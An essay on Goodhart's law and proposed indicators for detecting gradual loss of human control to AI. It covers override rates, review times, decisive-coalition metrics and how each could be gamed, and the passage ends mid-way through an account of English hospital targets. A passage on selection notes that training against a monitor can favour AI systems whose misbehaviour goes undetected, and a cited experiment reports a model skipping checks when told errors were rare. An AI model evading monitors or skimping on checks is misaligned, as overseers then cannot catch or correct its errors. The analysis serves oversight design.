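# Goodhart's law and the indicators meant to warn that a society is losing its ability to correct itself

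## What the warning indicators measure and how measures fail under pressure

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a worse guide to events once someone uses it to control them. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about monetary policy in 1975, and people have since applied it to exam results, hospital waiting times, crime figures and the training of machine-learning systems. It also bears on recent research into the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that societies may hand decisions to AI systems one by one, each time for sensible reasons, until people have lost the influence needed to change course. Because no single step need look alarming, several researchers want governments or independent organisations to track warning signs. These would also be statistical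 measures, and some of the people responsible for the figures would have good reason to make them look better than they should.

No government is known to run such a monitoring regime yet, so most of the evidence on how one would work comes from fields with longer records of measurement, such as health care, schooling, pollution control and official statistics.

### Proxies, drift and corrective capacity

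A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery company that pays its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day. The company counts a parcel as delivered when the driver scans its barcode at the address, so a driver can earn the bonus by scanning each code at the right door and keeping the parcel.

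Proxy drift is the growing gap between a proxy and its goal as people or machines pursue the proxy, in this case the gap between parcels scanned and parcels delivered. Drift is ordinary and often does little lasting harm, because customers complain, a manager changes the rule, and the parcels start to arrive. On a larger scale, a society's corrective capacity is its ability to notice that a proxy has drifted, decide to change course and make the change take effect. A warning indicator is a tracked measure meant to show, early enough to act, that this capacity is shrinking.

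Noticing, deciding and making the change take effect correspond to the control loop that Chin and colleagues take from cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves. A system senses the state of its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. Then it senses again, and this time the reading includes whatever the last intervention changed. Any of the steps can fail while the others work:

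- Sensing fails when the data are late, coarse or skewed. A bus company that cuts routes on the evidence of its timetable app will hardly see its elderly passengers, who seldom use the app.
- Decision-making fails through paralysis, rigidity or corrupted judgement. Before the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, engineers had identified the danger that cold weather posed to the shuttle's seals, and managers under schedule pressure launched anyway.
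- Intervention fails when the action comes too late, lands in the wrong place or does not happen at all. In the early 2000s, civilian ambulance crews who followed the standard protocol for catastrophic bleeding from a limb could give worse care than the best available, because the protocols had not caught up with the case for tourniquets.

A country can have excellent statistics and very little ability to correct itself. An indicator that measures only how well a society detects problems, such as the number of independent statistical series or the freedom of the press, would look healthy even in a country whose parliament cannot act on what it learns.

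A society's ability to correct itself also depends on speed. Chin and colleagues treat the "(self-)corrective capacity" of a democracy as a case of requisite variety, the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a system needs enough different responses, available quickly enough, to cope with the disturbances it meets. Their example is a society that holds elections too far apart, or that has no means of removing a leader between them. Such a society may correct itself more slowly than it drifts, even if each step of its corrective loop works.

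Some social theorists reject this picture. Watson and Brezovec (2025) hold that outsiders can perturb a political system but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that a body controls a system, in every sense that matters for their purpose, if it observes the system, shapes its conditions and reliably moves it toward a desired outcome. That reply works well enough for a ministry or a company, but it is weaker for humanity as a whole, which by their own account has no defined seat of authority, no explicit objectives and no loop that anyone designed.

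So an indicator has to specify whose capacity it tracks, because a single number for society would average one group's gains with another's losses. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to an actor and to a level of goals, and they mention the Dutch case in which AI wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud. A tax or welfare office with such a system may sense, decide and intervene faster than before, while the people it flags may find it harder to get an error corrected.

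### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern each claimed

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of particular measures of the money supply, because those measures had moved with spending and prices in past data. The relationships then broke down. Goodhart acknowledges, in a recollection reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), that the oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed them anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a passing joke. His evidence was suggestive but far from a test, since it compared only a few monetary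 series in a turbulent decade.

Goodhart's claim is about a relationship between two quantities, and it can hold even if no one cheats. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart’s Law?*, restricts the claim to real regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. If those institutions change, for example because people start using the regularity to steer, the regularity may lose its basis.

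In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, the American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) wrote about evaluating social programmes. He worked from a paper he had presented in Hungary in May 1974, before Goodhart's remark in Sydney. Under Campbell's law, the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first half is close to Goodhart but brings in people and their motives. The second half has no counterpart in Goodhart's sentence. On Campbell's account, a school that teaches to the test gets both a misleading score and worse teaching.

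The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote about audit in British universities in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is easier to remember than the others but cruder. Campbell described corruption that increases with use, and Goodhart described a tendency, while Strathern's wording implies that a measure fails as soon as it becomes a target.

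These differences matter in practice to anyone designing warning indicators. If Goodhart is right, an indicator may stop tracking corrective capacity even where everybody behaves honestly. If Campbell is right, the indicator may also damage that capacity, for instance when officials spend time documenting oversight instead of exercising it. Strathern's wording, taken literally, would make any regime with targets pointless, which is a stronger claim than either older statement supports. How much an indicator degrades probably depends on its stakes, meaning the rewards, penalties or political consequences attached to its reading.

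### Four mechanisms

None of these statements explains how the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a goal G but cannot observe it, and so acts on a metric M instead, for example by accepting only cases where M exceeds a cut-off.

In the **regressional** form, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise. Choosing the cases with the highest M favours lucky noise as well as high G, so G in those cases will on average be lower than M suggests. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the expected genuine share of a score's distance above the average equals the variance of G divided by the sum of the two variances. For example, a monitoring body might rank government agencies by how often their staff override an AI recommendation, as a sign of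 independent judgement. If luck and real differences between agencies vary equally, an agency that scores ten points above the average is expected to be only five points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric, though collecting data over a longer period will shrink it.

In **extremal** failure, the relationship between M and G holds in the range where someone observed it but fails outside that range. The analyst may have fitted too simple a curve, with an error too small to see in ordinary data, or a different process may take over beyond a certain point. For example, officials who have twenty minutes to decide a case rather than two may well give it more thought. But a monitoring body that prefers longer times will give its highest rating to an office where the average is three weeks, which probably has a backlog.

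In the **causal** variant, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. Labour's share of national income could serve as a warning indicator, on the reasoning that firms and states pay attention to people whose work they need. A government worried by a falling share might subsidise wages until the share recovers, but employers would need their workers no more than they did before the subsidy. This failure involves no deception or missing data, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that it can occur without any uncertainty.

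In the **adversarial** form, people with their own goals respond to the metric. In the simplest model, the regulator's metric is her goal plus an unrelated factor X, and an agent who knows this selects cases by the product of his own goal and X. Across all possible cases, that product has no correlation with the agent's goal. Among the cases that pass the regulator's cut-off, X tends to be high, so the correlation is positive and her rule ends up serving the agent. Suppose a monitoring body scores public boards by how many of their seats are held by humans. A supplier of AI systems could concentrate on large boards whose members read only the briefings its systems write. These boards score well, though the supplier's systems shape most of their decisions. The regulator can make matters worse by paying people according to the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the perhaps legendary story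 that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led some people to breed them.

The adversarial category covers two kinds of conduct. Gaming means changing behaviour so that an indicator improves while the thing it stands for does not. Tampering means changing the data, the method or the people who measure. The other three mechanisms can spoil an indicator even in a society with no dishonest officials, and they need different remedies. Keeping secret what will be measured may hinder an opponent, but it does nothing about noise or a wage subsidy. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that all these effects depend in size on how much optimising power people direct at the proxy, and AI systems add to that power.

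### The indicators proposed so far

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and states have stayed roughly in line with human interests partly because they could not run without human participation. Their proposed metrics track how far that need is disappearing. The economic metrics include the share of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the amount of money those systems spend without supervision, as well as labour's share of national income. The cultural metrics are the proportion of widely consumed content that AI produces, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI systems are. The political metrics are the complexity of legislation (a sign of whether people can still follow it), the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security services, and the power of ordinary democratic procedures to influence outcomes. They want the three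 areas watched together because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on swaying law and public opinion in favour of more replacement.

Most of these metrics measure how much AI is present rather than how well a society can correct itself. A newspaper industry that drafts half its articles with AI may still find and correct its errors. The position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) restates the research priorities of Kulveit and colleagues, which include distinguishing useful assistance from the displacement of human influence and finding the thresholds beyond which the loss of that influence becomes critical. Until someone does both, a rise in AI-written content is hard to interpret as a warning of anything in particular. The forecast behind the metrics is also disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?*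 (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming uninterrupted technical progress and leaving out how societies absorb and reshape a technology.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes more exact indicators. They are based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members, when they agree, settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any one member left. The proposed indicators are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

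Suppose an appeals board has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members who agree can decide a case, but two cannot, so the minimal decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. Now suppose AI systems take over the seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI systems | Minimal coalitions of people only | Mixed | AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
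| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The size of a minimal coalition stays at three as AI members replace people, so the change shows up in the coalitions' composition rather than their size. The first replacement removes six of the ten ways in which people could decide among themselves. With two AI members, the people can still prevail on their own, but only if all three agree, and with three AI members they cannot. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. Under human disenfranchisement, their name for removing people from decision-making roles, the minimal coalition shrinks. Two people suffice on a board of three, and a sole remaining member decides alone. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies the same notion to agents who pool their beliefs, uses the standard term "dictator" for the sole member of a decisive coalition.

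Their remaining pathway, AI agenda control, is harder to count. If an AI system draws up the shortlist from which five people choose, the table still shows ten coalitions of people and none of machines. To detect the system's control, the analyst would have to start from all the options that existed before the shortlist and find that no group of people on the board could have secured the ones the system dropped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that formal authority could persist after effective influence has gone. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost for good every realistic means of restoring that influence.

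Moon and Boudreaux also define an end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Monitors could estimate how far an institution is from that state. The definition needs care because a human jury that must be unanimous also has just one minimal coalition, the whole jury. Whether this structure is alarming depends on who is in the coalition and whether anyone can change its membership.

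In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux names trends that an organisation could track without any mathematics: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the system handles. He emphasises the direction of these trends over time, because thousands of delegations can each make sense and together leave no person deciding anything. The trends measure something close to the decision step of the control loop, but each is ambiguous on its own. For example, overrides may become rarer because staff have given up or because the system has improved.

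Very little of this is in use. Statistical offices have published labour's share of income for decades, but for other purposes. A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, aims to gather metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, with gradual disempowerment specifically in mind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) is one of the few studies that actually measure disempowerment, which it examines in real-world use of language models. It covers individual users, and extending it to society relies on a conditional argument. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from what people alone would value, and still outcompete others because they are more efficient, then more and more important work will depart in the same way. AI companies test their models for traits such as deception, but those tests assess the models themselves, and Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose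 control through systems far less capable than those the tests are designed for.

Kulveit and colleagues' remaining metrics, the coalition metrics and Boudreaux's trends are all proposals. Moon and Boudreaux state that no widely accepted metrics exist for this kind of erosion, and RAND is still developing the "agency audits" that would apply its model to new AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to, with the expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation they have kept. That would test corrective capacity directly, whereas with the other measures it has to be inferred from head counts and rates.

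Tracking an indicator gives people little reason to manipulate it. Moon and Boudreaux also ask policymakers to consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for fields such as democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. Once there is a minimum, every organisation near it benefits from a better count, whether or not its people gain any influence. Staff told to override more often, for example, can comply by changing trivial details. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a society's repairs to its proxies eventually stop working. Corrective capacity is hard to measure, so every indicator of it is also a proxy. If governments and companies begin to act on these indicators, it is unclear why they would hold up better than the proxies whose drift they are supposed to reveal.

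## Predicting how each indicator would be gamed

Some warning indicators will resist gaming better than others, and the designers of a monitoring regime can judge which ones before publishing any figures. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, calls this pre-gaming. Once someone proposes a metric, the designers imagine how the people it measures could game it, then change the metric or the rewards attached to it to make gaming harder.

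The idea is close to research on planning by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which the psychologist Gary Klein later popularised as the "pre-mortem", in which a team supposes that its project has already failed and works backwards to the causes. A team designing a warning indicator could suppose that the reading has looked healthy for five years while officials lost the ability to correct the AI systems they use, and then ask what everyone did in that time.

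Manheim warns that organisations often run such exercises badly, and that the resulting fixes can do harm. A school that counts teachers' hours in the classroom may discourage them from planning lessons and consulting colleagues. If the school then sets required hours for each activity, teachers can no longer choose what helps their own pupils most. A similar problem could arise in AI oversight. A monitoring body (the organisation that chooses, collects and publishes the indicators) might worry about fake overrides and demand a written reason for every override. Reviewers could still accept a recommendation with one click, so disagreeing would take more work than agreeing, and the rule would probably reduce honest disagreement.

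Pre-gaming is one entry in a longer list of strategies. Four others also concern how designers go about their work: checking that the goal is coherent, thinking through what causes what, holding structured discussions where goals conflict, and setting dates to review how people behave once the metric is in use. The rest are choices about the metric itself:

- drawing on new sources of data, which people have not yet learned to exploit
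- using several measures instead of one, which does little good if the same trick beats them all
- combining measures into one score, which makes gaming harder but also makes the weak points harder for the designers to find
- keeping the metric secret, which works until people infer what it is
- choosing the metric, or the weights within it, after people have acted
- randomising the weights
- adding human judgement, such as peer evaluation
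- setting a standard to meet instead of a quantity to maximise
- giving up on measurement where the incentives would do more harm than good

Manheim compares these strategies on availability of data, cost, speed of feedback, simplicity, fairness and resistance to corruption, and none of them improves all six. Randomised weights, for example, are harder to game but look less fair to the people they affect. Pre-gaming helps designers choose between the strategies. If it reveals weaknesses they cannot remove, secrecy is a suitable choice, provided that the people concerned understand the goal and cannot easily guess the metric.

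### Four questions for each candidate

A monitoring body can predict gaming by asking the same four questions about each candidate indicator: who gains from a good reading, whether faking one is easier than improving what the indicator measures, whether the people being measured can see the scoring rule, and how long gaming takes to produce a benefit. The last question matters because an official who expects to change jobs in two years has little reason to start a deception that takes five to work, and because people learn fastest from tricks that work immediately.

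The table applies these questions to eight candidate indicators. The entries are judgements about how each count works, because hardly anyone has yet used these indicators to monitor a society's ability to correct itself.

| Indicator | Who gains from a good reading | Cheapest fake, compared with repair | Is the rule visible? | When gaming pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | An agency that must show real human review | Overriding trivial details; far cheaper | Yes | Within days |
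| Review time per decision | The same agency, and reviewers accused of rushing | Leaving the case open on screen; almost free | Yes | At once |
| Number of audit findings | The audited office if few is good, the auditor if many is good | Narrowing the audit, or splitting one fault into several; cheaper | Usually | At the next audit |
| Time to correct known errors | The office that made the errors | Logging errors late, or closing files without a repair; cheaper unless outsiders check | Yes | Within weeks |
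| Regulator staffing | A government accused of neglect | Hiring juniors or relabelling posts; cheaper, though salaries still cost money | Yes | Within a budget year |
| Human share of decisive coalitions | Any body close to a required minimum, and its AI supplier | Keeping the human members but letting AI draw up their options; cheaper | Yes | When the minimum takes effect |
| Number of appeals against AI decisions | An agency that presents few appeals as satisfaction | Making the procedure obscure; cheaper | Yes | Within months |
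| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch unaided | Reviewers and their managers | Finding out which cases are planted; otherwise about as costly as proper checking | The rule is, the cases are not | After a leak |

Most of the ways to fake these indicators take little effort, and the people who would try them can see the rule. Moon and Boudreaux's measure, the human share of decisive coalitions, is vulnerable to gaming despite its mathematical precision, because it doesn't account for who controls the shortlist.

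The count of audit findings can be gamed in either direction. If the monitoring body treats few findings as a good sign, the audited office will press for narrower audits. If it treats many findings as a sign of vigilance, auditors can report one fault as five. Designers need to predict how an indicator like this would be gamed under both readings.

The number of appeals has the same defect. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not appeal because they do not know the procedure or fear that a complaint will count against them. It recommends reading the number of appeals together with tests of how accessible the procedure is, the average processing time, the share of corrections accepted and the rate at which the same problem recurs. It also recommends checking that a different person re-examines the case. The recurrence rate would also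 be useful alongside the time taken to correct errors, because an office can close a file in a day without fixing anything, but the same error will then probably recur.

Staffing is an intermediate case. Adding two hundred posts to a regulator costs money, so a rise in staffing shows at least some willingness to spend. It does not show that the new staff can understand the systems they inspect, or that a minister will let them act on what they find.

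### An override rate that stays at 5 per cent

Suppose a welfare agency's AI system makes 1,000 recommendations a month, of which 60 are wrong. Human reviewers can override any recommendation, and the monitoring body publishes the override rate as a sign that people still exercise judgement. In the first month, reviewers override 45 of the wrong recommendations and 5 of the right ones. A year later the system makes just as many mistakes, but reviewers now override 10 wrong recommendations and 40 harmless ones, perhaps by moving a payment date or rewording a letter.

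| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 45 | 10 |
| Right or harmless ones overridden | 5 | 40 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of errors caught | 75% | 17% |
| Errors that take effect | 15 | 50 |

The published rate is 5 per cent both times, but the number of mistakes that reach the public has more than tripled. This is decoupling, which means that an indicator no longer moves with what it was chosen to track. Nobody has falsified a record, and an outside observer would see a flat trend.

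One remedy is to compare the override rate with the machine's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which sets out conditions for effective human review, lists this comparison among its indicators, on the reasoning that an operator who never overrides a fallible machine is not reviewing. The comparison exposes reviewers who have stopped reviewing altogether, but it fails in the welfare agency, where the override rate of 5 per cent is close to the error rate of 6 per cent in both months.

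Auditing a sample of overrides would work better. In a random sample of ten, an auditor would expect to find nine justified in the first month and two a year later. But the reviewers could defeat this check too, by dropping the 40 empty overrides and keeping the 10 sound ones. Every override in the sample would then look justified, and 50 errors would still get through. The override rate would fall to 1 per cent, however, so the two measures are more informative together than either alone.

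*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also proposes auditing a sample of agreements to find rubber-stamping. This audit looks for missed errors directly, but they are rare. Among 100 agreements, an auditor would expect to find one or two mistakes in the first month and about five a year later, a difference that chance could easily hide. The auditor must also work out the right answer in every case, which takes longer than counting.

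The same work recommends that reviewers document a reason whether they agree or disagree with the machine, so that disagreeing takes no extra paperwork. It also recommends that they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, and that overriding it not harm their careers where managers also measure throughput. In RAND's interview, Boudreaux says he similarly writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him.

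### How often review is a formality

The welfare agency is invented, but lawmakers have given real agencies a motive to behave like it. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted legislation. Many allow an algorithm to be used only if a human is involved. The European Union's data protection law restricts significant decisions based "solely on automated processing", and Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews them. An agency that can point to a reviewer therefore gains permission to use the system, whether or not the reviewer catches any errors. Some guidance in the survey also treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the machine too often. That rule gives the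 agency a reason to want some disagreement, but little reason to care which decisions the reviewers dispute.

According to Green, most of the research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and when they do override an algorithm they often choose the wrong cases. As a result, Green argues, requiring oversight gives false reassurance about faulty systems and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to junior staff. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and get public approval before using it.

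More recent experiments mostly support the first criticism. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six small tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The programmers had been told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They resolved the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

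These results count against asking reviewers how sure they are. In another set of experiments, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for following an AI agent's steps. Users of the interface felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

Review time would be easy to fake, although it looks like a better indicator at first. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but they had no reason to fake the time. They spent 62 per cent of the task without typing when they caught a defect, compared with about 43 per cent when they missed it, and the amount of cursor movement made no difference. Software that logs keystrokes cannot distinguish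 someone who is reading carefully from someone who has left the desk. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart signals, but neither reliably showed whether a person was about to catch the mistake.

A short review can also be a good one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined the checks that courts make before they rule for a plaintiff whose opponent has not responded. People with an AI assistant spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, and their average accuracy rose by 6.0 per cent. Under a minimum review time, this improvement would have counted as a decline.

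*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites 2024 reports by Human Rights Watch and Abraham that officers using AI-assisted military targeting approved the system's outputs in as little as twenty seconds, checking mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Review time is meaningful only relative to how long a competent person would need for the task. Twenty seconds might be ample for reviewing a spam filter's output, but it is alarming for a targeting decision.

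None of this evidence comes from a whole society, and little of it comes from ordinary offices. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a field split between conceptual work and controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks, with research on real settings only beginning. The experiments show that a person can be present, busy and confident without checking much, but not how common this is in a tax office or a ministry. A monitoring body therefore has no normal override rate to compare its own figures with.

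### Tampering, and selection that nobody intends

Pre-gaming should cover tampering with the data as well as gaming, in which people change what they do, such as reviewers who override trivial details. Tampering includes deleting inconvenient cases from the log or pressuring the statistician. World Bank staff tampered with the *Doing Business* ranking when they altered country data. To anticipate tampering, Manheim suggests asking who has access to the data and could change it, and whether administrators could manipulate the metric as well as the people it measures. For the override rate, the agency itself or the supplier whose software keeps the log may be able to change the data.

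An indicator can also become decoupled without anyone cheating. Suppose a ministry has forty local offices, each with its own review habits, and every year it tells the offices with poor readings to copy those with good ones. Some of the good readings come from careful work and some from habits that happen to score well, such as opening all the files in the morning and deciding them after lunch. The ministry cannot tell these apart, so it spreads both. After several years, most offices may have adopted habits that produce good readings.

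Purchasing can have a similar effect. If an agency tries several AI systems and keeps the one whose recommendations its staff override least, it may have chosen the most accurate system or the one whose mistakes look most plausible, like the defects that slipped past the programmers. Training can do this more quickly. When developers train an AI system against a monitor that penalises visible misbehaviour, the training may favour versions whose misbehaviour the monitor does not detect.

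People also check less over time for ordinary reasons. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user described inspecting an AI tool's work at first, then letting it run unchecked once it seemed reliable. The experiment offers weak evidence that vigilance fades quickly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had ended in a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came between the failure and the defect. Those numbers are small, and the tasks varied considerably in difficulty.

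The problem gets worse when AI agents produce more than people can review, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls "oversight saturation". Repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and over time they may lose the skills the work requires. Saturation can be well advanced before any failure gets through, so the organisation has no incident to alert it.

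A favourable indicator could weaken the behaviour it measures, as Campbell feared, because a human reviewer who reads that oversight is working very well has a reason to relax. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a language model that checked briefs for a client. When the model was told that 3 per cent of drafts were faulty, though the true figure was 30 per cent, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of the briefs. When it was given the true rate, it always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. The experiment used only one model and wrote the costs of checking into the model's instructions, so it is weak evidence about people.

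Selection without intent is hard to police because there is no motive or falsified record for an investigator to find, and penalties do not deter it. To detect it, a monitoring body has to compare the indicator with other evidence of whether errors are still coming to light.

### Does every indicator fail?

The four questions suggest two kinds of exception to Goodhart's law, although Strathern's wording can be read to mean that every indicator fails once people care about it.

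Some indicators resist gaming because faking a good reading takes about as much work as earning one. The best candidate in the table is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch unaided, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring periodically. A reviewer who does not know which recommendations are false has no obvious way to find them except to check. The reviewers have to work unaided because an office could otherwise pass the test by giving the cases to a second AI system. That might be a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it would not show what the staff could do if both systems were wrong.

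The protection depends on the planted errors staying hidden and resembling real ones. If they are all misplaced decimal points, reviewers will learn to look for those. *Counting the Bandages* cites work by Kumar and colleagues, who found that testing with planted defects can overstate how well reviewers detect mistakes. Leaks would quickly make the measure useless, because getting the answer key would cost far less than training reviewers.

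An exercise in which an office works for a week without its AI system would be similarly hard to game. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to keep the expertise they would need to take decisions back, and staff who have lost that expertise will struggle to clear a week's cases. The office might still prepare for an announced date by bringing in retired colleagues. Time to correct errors could also be hard to game if outsiders reported the errors and confirmed the repairs, because the office would then not control when the measurement started or stopped.

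Other indicators are unlikely to be gamed because nobody gains from a good reading. This has been true of labour's share of national income for most of its history, since no single employer would profit from raising it. An anonymous survey asking reviewers how often they feel able to disagree might be equally safe if managers never saw results for individual offices.

That kind of safety depends on circumstances and can vanish without any change to the indicator. Once a government promises to keep labour's share above some level, its ministers gain from a good figure and start looking for ways to produce one. Override rates and review times are the easiest figures to collect, but they are also among the easiest to fake. They are probably most useful to a monitoring body while no decisions depend on them.

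## Deciding what happens when an indicator moves

Suppose the rate at which reviewers override a welfare agency's AI system falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A law could suspend the agency's permission to use the system as soon as the rate falls below a set threshold. The monitoring body could instead send people to find out why reviewers now override the system so rarely. Or it could publish the new figure in its annual report and take no further action.

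An automatic penalty raises the stakes most, but publishing an indicator also raises them. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, cite anecdotal evidence that surgeons grew reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once death rates became public. Only about 2 per cent of patients die, so one extra death can greatly change a surgeon's death rate for the year.

### Rewarding one task out of several

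Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives the standard economic account of how rewards affect unmeasured work. In their model, an employee divides effort between several tasks, and the burden of working rises with total effort. The employer can pay for the results it measures but has to rely on goodwill for the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, because otherwise nobody would do the unmeasured tasks.

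One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it cannot. Leaving aside random error in the test, and provided the teacher does some of both, the best reward for the measured task is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of extra work on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of doing still more of it. The employee drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort for each extra unit of measured effort, so the best reward is the value of the measured work minus the value of the work it displaces.

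Suppose an extra hour of documenting overrides is worth 6 to the public, and an extra hour of learning how the AI system fails is worth 8. If each hour of documentation displaces half an hour of learning, the best reward is 6 − 4 = 2. If it displaces three-quarters of an hour, the best reward is zero. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −2, which would mean penalizing documentation. The agency is better off with no reward or penalty in that case if staff can effortlessly lower their own scores, because they would do so to raise their pay. This all holds even if the agency measures documentation perfectly. Random error lowers the best reward further, because cautious employees want compensation when luck affects their pay.

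In an extreme case, an employee divides the same limited attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the job is worthless if the unmeasured task is neglected. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best, because any bonus would lead the employee to put all their attention into the measured task. They use this result to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. Commercial builders' contracts often include one because commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

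Human oversight of AI may be close to this extreme. An agency that documents every override but employs nobody who understands the system can't correct much. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of job design suggests a partial solution, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another. An agency could give the staff who keep its decision log strict targets for completeness, which an auditor can check, and pay its reviewers a flat salary.

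### When faking costs less than repair

The teacher in the model neglects one task for another but does not cheat. Suppose instead that an office can raise its indicator by one point either by faking the result, which takes 3 units of effort, or by repairing whatever is wrong, which takes 10.

| Reward per point | Net gain from faking | Net gain from repair | What a self-interested office does |
|---|---|---|---|
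| 2 | −1 | −8 | Nothing |
| 5 | 2 | −5 | Fakes |
| 12 | 9 | 2 | Fakes, though repair would also pay |

Faking leaves the office 7 better off than repair at every level of reward, because the reward is the same for both. Raising the reward from 2 to 5 replaces an indicator that people ignore with one that is false. A reward of 12 would be enough to cover the repair, but the office would still do better by faking.

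The designer can only change the office's choice by making faking more expensive or repair cheaper. If the reward is 12 and auditors withhold it whenever they detect a fake, repair is the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 58 per cent. If a detected fake also brings a fine of 16, the chance only has to exceed 25 per cent. A grant for the repair also helps, because the office then pays less of the cost itself.

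The response to a reward also depends on people's own motives. An official who values an honest repair at 8 for its own sake would still do nothing without a reward. With a reward of 5, that official gains 3 from repairing and 2 from faking, and so repairs. A less conscientious colleague with the same target fakes the figures. Under the same stakes, one office can therefore improve while the next reports false figures, which is roughly what happened in English hospitals.

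### Targets in English hospitals

In 2001 the British government began publishing a star rating for each organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS), based on about 50 kinds of target. Managers with poor ratings risked dismissal, and those with good ones were inspected less. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar tax-funded services but did not use such ratings or sanctions. Bevan and Hood treat this difference as a natural experiment.

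The reported improvements were large. In March 2003, English hospitals reported that almost no patients had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission. In Scotland, 10 per cent of those waiting had waited that long, as had 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. In accident and emergency (A&E) departments, the share of patients who stayed over four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in spring 2004.

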